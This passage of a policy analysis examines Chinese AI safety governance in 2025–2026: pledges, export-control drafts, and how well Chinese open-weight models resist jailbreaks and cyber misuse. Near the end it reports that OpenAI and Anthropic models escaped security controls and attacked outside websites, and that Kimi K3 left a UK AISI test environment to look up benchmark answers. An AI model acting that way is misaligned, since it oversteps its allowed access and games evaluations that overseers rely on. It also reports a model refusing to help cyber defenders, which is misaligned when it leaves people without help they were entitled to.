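Some Chinese academics are more worried than CAICT's ranking suggests. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the machines or from malicious people. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, wrote in late 2025 that models with their safety training removed make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material, which is close to the main Western objection to open weights.

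In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job is to represent China abroad and that it doesn't appear set up to test Chinese models itself. Some of its members do test models, including for whether they would advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine but that the government backs the association mainly because it wants a place in global discussions.

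The gap between experts and officials also showed at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In November 2025 about 40 Chinese and foreign experts published a report there proposing joint restrictions on AI in sensitive CBRN and missile work, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly finds that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy.

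### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, cited Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The line represents safety rising in step with capability. Zhou combines it with yellow lines that serve as warnings and red lines that developers should not cross.

Red lines alone require little of a company until its model reaches a dangerous level, and then they require a great deal. The 45-degree rule requires some matching safety work for every gain in capability, so it demands more of a company whose model is a year behind. But the rule also lets a weaker model have weaker safeguards, so a company could cite it to defend thin protection on a model it considers harmless.

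A bigger problem is that safety has no natural unit, so the rule's usefulness depends on the tests behind it. The same developer may appear to be on the line when scored on refusing plain requests, but far below it when scored on resisting jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score about 100 on the first measure and almost zero on the second.

Zhou's laboratory has done more than most to supply such tests. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with red lines and early warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and several kinds of loss of control. Western companies' frameworks cover much the same risks. The Chinese framework is a non-binding guideline for developers, but by June 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai had had almost a year to adapt it. Copying it would have cost very little, so their lack of a published framework is hard to blame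 on a small budget.

### One word for safety and security

Translators of these statements have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan* (安全). In his speech Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version uses "security", while the translation in the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". A promise of *anquan* from a Chinese company might mean that its chatbot won't explain how to make a toxin, won't leak customers' data or won't criticise the Communist Party.

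Two contributors to the report on the 2026 conference describe the use of *anquan* differently. Paul Triolo writes that it has usually meant public safety and social stability, with less attention to cyber operations, CBRN or loss of control, but that this is beginning to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice it means security and control of information. Both could be right if Triolo was mainly listening to scientists and Graylin to people who deal with the CAC.

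This ambiguity has led to a dispute over the December 2024 pledge. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers in the pledge, because its promises resemble the Seoul commitments and sometimes use identical wording. He argues that China often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's own language, before it joins an international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 international statement on AI risks.

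China Media Project replied in July 2025 that the consensus was imaginary. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard on generative AI, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. They therefore knew what kind of test the regulator wanted when they promised to have experts attack their models. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

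China Media Project argues persuasively that companies have to test for political content, but this doesn't stop them from also testing for weapons risks. Singer's evidence is limited because similar wording doesn't show similar practice. CAICT's 2025 report offers some support for China Media Project, stating that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. But CAICT also tested coding models for malware, and the 2025 pledge added abuse in high-risk scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusal of every plain harmful request also suggests that DeepSeek's idea of safety extends beyond politics.

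American groups disagree even more. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, collects Chinese statements that it finds encouraging. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and rivalry between great powers. Even if CNAS is right, a party preoccupied with control has good reasons to fear terrorists and hackers who use AI. It has less reason to worry about their victims abroad, and that matters more for models that anyone in the world can download.

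### Is it the state's job?

A Chinese manager might take catastrophic misuse seriously and still do little about it, because he thinks the government should decide what is too dangerous. The labs tend to treat safety as compliance, which fits this explanation, and Graylin found that they already consider the rules burdensome. Singer notes that industry and government have closer ties in China than in the West, and that the industry ministry backed the 2024 pledge. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to expand the state's role by letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend AI projects that pose extreme risks.

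This division of labour is sensible in principle, because a start-up has no intelligence agency to tell it which groups are trying to make a weapon. But it works only if the state does its part, and no one has clearly been responsible for the risk from weapons.

- The CAC checks mainly content.
- CAICT's tests are voluntary and mostly anonymous.
- CnAISDA represents China abroad.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill, but Triolo finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release.

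A company that waited for government instructions on biology would have waited for years, and it could also have taken the silence as approval. Webster concludes from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't see the open distribution of these models as an unacceptable risk.

A company that leaves weapons to the state has a small *s*(*h*) in *E*(*h*) = *I* × *s*(*h*), and so does a company that thinks the danger is imaginary. A government order should change the first company's behaviour quickly, while the second would do the minimum. Z.ai doesn't fit either description very well, because it delayed GLM-5.3 before the government proposed its export ban.

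Voluntary pledges in China can also lead to binding rules. The industry alliance published recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that these became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules followed in 2021 and 2022, one to three years later. If the December 2024 pledge took a similar path, binding rules would arrive between late 2025 and late 2027.

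### Suspicion of American warnings

Many Chinese officials and executives see American warnings about AI safety as part of a campaign to hold China back. In his speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow Chinese labs more computing power. Others were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

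There are some grounds for the suspicion. The most prominent warnings about Chinese models come from a US government body and one of Z.ai's competitors. An incident in July 2026 also made strict safeguards look bad. According to Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin's report, an American closed model refused to help Hugging Face defend itself during a cyber incident involving OpenAI, and defenders used GLM-5.2 instead. A Z.ai engineer could reasonably conclude that a model that refuses less is sometimes safer.

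But suspicion of Americans can't explain everything, because CAICT found similar weaknesses in its own tests. The suspicion also seems weaker on misuse than on loss of control. Graylin thinks Chinese authorities are unlikely to support proposals about AI escaping human control, but that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical threats from criminals and terrorists may be viable. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone at the 2026 conference that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity in China. In September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control.

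### Do pledges predict safeguards?

Signing a pledge has been a poor guide to how well a company protects its models, in both countries.

| Company | Seoul commitments at the summit | Chinese pledge, 2024 | What outside testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests; simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed | V4-Pro refused plain requests but gave in to 98–100% of low-skill attacks |
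| Moonshot | No | No | Kimi K3's safeguards didn't hinder exploit testing |
| Anthropic | Signed | Not applicable | Attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude |
| xAI | Signed | Not applicable | Grok is much easier to jailbreak than Claude |

Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai signed the most pledges and perhaps has the best safeguards, but the difference is small and each row covers different tests. Anthropic and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments, but their safeguards differ greatly. An individual's signature is even weaker evidence about a company. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed the Shanghai Consensus alongside Zhu of StepFun, and xAI still got an F in the AI Safety Index.

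American companies have also weakened their safety pledges. Axios described a wider retreat in 2026, beyond the changes to xAI's framework. Vague Chinese pledges therefore can't be the main reason for the difference in safeguards, because American companies backed away from firmer ones.

The Chinese pledge includes a promise to have experts attack each model before release, which is unusually easy for outsiders to check. DeepSeek signed the pledge in December 2024, yet a public jailbreak written for its previous model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Either DeepSeek's testers never tried that jailbreak, or they tried it and the company released the model anyway.

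## Did safeguards improve when capability and official concern rose?

DeepSeek left an old jailbreak working in 2026, but other Chinese developers began to act against cyber misuse in the second half of that year. Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights because of its hacking ability, Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking ability, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. Over the same months, the models became much better at hacking and officials spoke more about the danger. The order of these events gives some idea of why the companies acted.

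| Date in 2026 | Event | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| From June | Commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access with AI companies | None announced |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | None reported |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 and delays its weights by two weeks | Warnings to owners of flawed software |
| September | CAC flags biological risks and loss of control | None announced |
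| 16 October | Commerce ministry proposes new export controls | Would ban exports of AI that generates malware |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; weights follow on 4 November | Less hacking material in training |
| Early November | State planning agency says it is speeding up safety standards | None yet |
| November | Tencent releases Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions |
| November | Alibaba launches a Qwen flagship without its weights | No download |
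| December | DeepSeek adopts a policy on releasing weights | Tests of the bare model before a download |

As far as public reports show, none of these steps made a model better at refusing harmful requests.

### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws. According to baeke.info (2026), which relays the company's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

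Z.ai's most useful step was probably warning software owners about flaws in their code. Working with Chinese security teams, it used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and experts rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. On average, the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years. Z.ai lists them in a public ledger. When baeke.info reported on the ledger, Z.ai had disclosed 53 flaws and was withholding details of the other 2,383 while the owners wrote fixes.

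Repairing a flaw protects its owner against every model, and nobody can undo the repair by retraining GLM-5.3. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, since security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August had the tool that found the flaws, and there is no public count of how many owners had finished their repairs by then.

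The delay also applied only to the download. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's API and coding products, according to SemiAnalysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploits. The delay did give Z.ai a chance to cancel the download release, which it couldn't have reversed.

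Z.ai's two-week security delay also wasn't much longer than an ordinary gap between launching a model and releasing its weights. Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. That gap was three days shorter than Z.ai's delay.

When Irregular later tested the released GLM-5.3, the model didn't refuse any offensive tasks. Z.ai may have spent the two weeks on controls for its API, or on measuring the model and warning software owners. It may also have decided that refusals weren't worth adding to weights that anyone can alter. The company took the danger seriously enough to delay a release in a very competitive market, but then published a model that would help almost anyone attack a network. The ledger also serves as advertising, because a list of 2,436 flaws is an impressive demonstration of the product.

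### The draft export rule

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of 14 of them outright and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It isn't clear whether either rule would cover a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can do both but mostly writes ordinary software.

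Large models have separate rules. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or core code of a model that passes any one of these thresholds:

- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest have used about a fifth of that computation. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, passed the second. Reports differ on whether the size limit applies only to models trained on "important data", which China defines by its sensitivity for national security, the economy and public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the limit as applying to those models, while Shivam's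 *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control.

The rule is poorly targeted at misuse. Its size limit would catch Kimi K3, which was only moderately good at hacking, and miss GLM-5.3, which was much better but has fewer than 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it made a top-ten ranking, which a model could also do by being unusually safe. Shivam adds that the controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, although outside testers have found DeepSeek's and Z.ai's APIs easy to misuse. An export rule would also do little about attackers inside China.

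The rule makes more sense as a way to protect a valuable technology. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years Beijing has used the list for technologies that give it leverage abroad, such as rare earth processing, and that the draft would also cover foreign takeovers like Meta's attempt to buy the Chinese-founded start-up Manus. The other additions include solar panels and gene therapy. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

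But concern about misuse is also part of the motive. The Straits Times reported that a ministry spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. That concern explains a ban on exporting malware generators better than a wish for leverage does.

Legal scholars had suggested something similar months earlier. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at a May roundtable convened by a court under the Supreme People's Court. Companies would register basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. By late July, state television was explaining the idea to the public through a commentary account it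 runs.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's list is based on the harm a model could enable, rather than mostly on its size and rank as in the ministry's draft, so it would probably have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

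The draft also leaves considerable room for open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now. The exemption could encourage companies to rush releases, since they gain by publishing large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out.

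### How much did Moonshot remove?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer weakening its own model. During training, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot then removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

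Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The scores below are Moonshot's, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

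| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

News reports describe K3.1 Pro as having reduced hacking ability. It is weaker than the version Moonshot could have released, but it solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Further training raised K3's score by 57.2 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

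Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds hides part of the effect. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success on every task, the score would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^3. Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would then imply single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. These estimates are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. Still, after the removal, a patient attacker probably needs a few extra attempts on many of the tasks, and running an agent again is cheap.

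Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark despite the removal. Moonshot reports 74.7% for its model on ExploitBench, while Z.ai reported 78.0% for Mythos 5.

Moonshot defends the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot claims that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But unguarded weights can still do harm when guarded models are more capable. A better argument is that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scores higher than K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own table. If that is right, K3.1 Pro adds less danger than its score suggests, but the comparison depends on a single company's private test.

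The comparison with and without the removal is still valuable. Chinese developers have rarely published dangerous-capability results with a release, and Maier suggests that other companies, open and closed, could be asked for the same figures. The licence shows less attention to misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its two conditions are that large companies that resell the model pay and that large products display the model's name. Moonshot could have used the same agreements to ask hosts to block attackers.

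Less is known about the other two November releases. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release, but not how or by how much. They also say the new Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot models are better at defence.

Keeping Qwen's weights private could be the strongest step, but only if Alibaba adds good safeguards to its own service. A simple jailbreak worked on its earlier Qwen3-Max model.

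### Who has checked the new models?

Independent groups appear to have published no safeguard tests of K3.1 Pro, Hy4 or the new Qwen by December. Nobody seems to have run CAISI's malicious requests on K3.1 Pro, with or without a jailbreak, though outsiders did measure how useful it is. ITHome reports that Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions go, placed K3.1 Pro first among open models after more than 17,500 sessions.

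Moonshot's scores also don't measure refusals. Even if K3.1 Pro is less skilled at hacking than it might have been, it could still help anyone who asks, as Kimi K3 did when British and American testers examined it.

Some improvement may have begun before any of these steps. In May, Concordia AI reported, based on its risk monitor, that frontier models' misuse safeguards were improving while their safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

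### Biology got less attention

All the reported company steps between August and November concerned hacking. Moonshot removed cyber data, Tencent reduced cyber functions, and Z.ai warned about software flaws. No company was reported to have removed dangerous virology from its training data, although the CAC flagged biological risks in September.

Chinese models' ability in biology doesn't explain the difference, since they have nearly caught up in biology but still trail in hacking. In Moonshot's figures, which ITHome reproduces, K3.1 Pro scores 80.6% on the biology benchmark BioMysteryBench, compared with 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.9% for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash are within a point or so of K3.1 Pro. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro is well behind Astra's 100%. A high score on BioMysteryBench doesn't mean that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but a company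 that bases its precautions on capability would want to check whether it could.

Moonshot also used data filtering against cyber misuse, where it helps less than it does against biological misuse. A company could have good reasons to start with cyber. Hackers were already using Chinese models, cyber skill is easy to score, and staff who build coding models know what an exploit looks like. According to Ding and Anderson, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach the point where models could do real harm. He seems to see biology as the next problem.

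The government's priorities fit this pattern. The draft export rule lists malware and vulnerability discovery, but as far as press accounts show, the only biology it covers is commercial technology such as gene-therapy platforms.

### What the draft ban cannot explain

Ding and Anderson write that companies released models with reduced cyber abilities "following a government proposal" to ban their export. Given the dates, the proposal is a plausible cause of the reductions at Tencent and Alibaba, an unlikely one at Moonshot, and an impossible one at Z.ai.

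Nine weeks before the ministry published the draft, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft came out. It could have rewritten its announcement in that week, but it could hardly have removed data from two stages of training, retrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and compared it with the unfiltered version. Moonshot almost certainly decided to remove the data before 16 October. CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek can't be the cause either, because the attacks it describes began on 17 October and continued past Moonshot's launch.

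Companies may have felt pressure before the draft appeared. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) says that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, in private meetings involving companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

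This pressure could explain Z.ai's caution, but not the steps it took. A two-week delay followed by a free worldwide download would do nothing for officials worried about losing a national asset to foreigners, and warning the owners of flawed software makes sense only as protection against hackers. Reports of the meetings don't name Moonshot, which published Kimi K3's weights on schedule during the talks.

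The draft didn't stop releases, either. It required companies to register covered exports immediately, before the rule became final, and K3.1 Pro is above the size threshold. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after launch. The gap was almost the same for Kimi K3, so there is no sign that the draft delayed or rushed the release. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form may cover open-sourcing, but what counts as exporting a model is still unsettled, so Moonshot may not have had to register.

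The draft is a better explanation for Alibaba. The company attended the ministry's meetings. Its largest Qwen models exceed 2 trillion parameters, and the Straits Times reports that it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. Selling such a model through an API would avoid the licence for exporting weights. But Alibaba had kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models closed before the draft existed. Webster thinks the most likely reason for closing the Qwen 3.6 models was money, since a cloud company gains customers by hosting the model itself.

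The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further in a joint report on Chinese models, arguing that open release is a deliberate state-backed strategy and that "the monetization phase has begun". The committee wants Americans to depend less on these models, which gives it a reason to interpret open release as a state plan. Commercial motives explain the Qwen decision without such a plan.

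### Capability, incidents and imitation

Rising capability fits the order of events better than the draft does. There were no reported precautions when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, or when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, which scored 32.2%. The delay came with GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, and the removal of data came with K3.1 Pro, which still scored 74.7%. These scores come from different testers and cover only two companies. Official concern and other factors were also rising during those months, so the pattern can't prove that capability was the cause.

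DeepSeek is the main exception. Its V4.1-Flash outperformed K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, yet DeepSeek isn't among the companies that Ding and Anderson credit with reducing offensive ability. A dangerous score seems to have led only some companies to act.

American events may have helped. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got out of a UK AISI test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had already accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company had reasons to look responsible abroad.

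Anthropic had already set an example by restricting Mythos and then, according to Webster, developing a weaker version for the public. Moonshot's approach is similar, except that it gave its weaker version away while Anthropic kept control of its own. Chinese experts have told Webster that the Americans will probably meet any extraordinary danger first, which gives followers time to react. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well for hacking. Relying on such a warning is a worse plan for biology, where the first visible sign of danger might be an outbreak.

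Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. In the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. The attacks CrowdStrike described in October were serious, but they hit organisations outside China. On 2 November the World Internet Conference, which the CAC co-hosts, opened with open source as its main theme, and two days later anyone could download K3.1 Pro.
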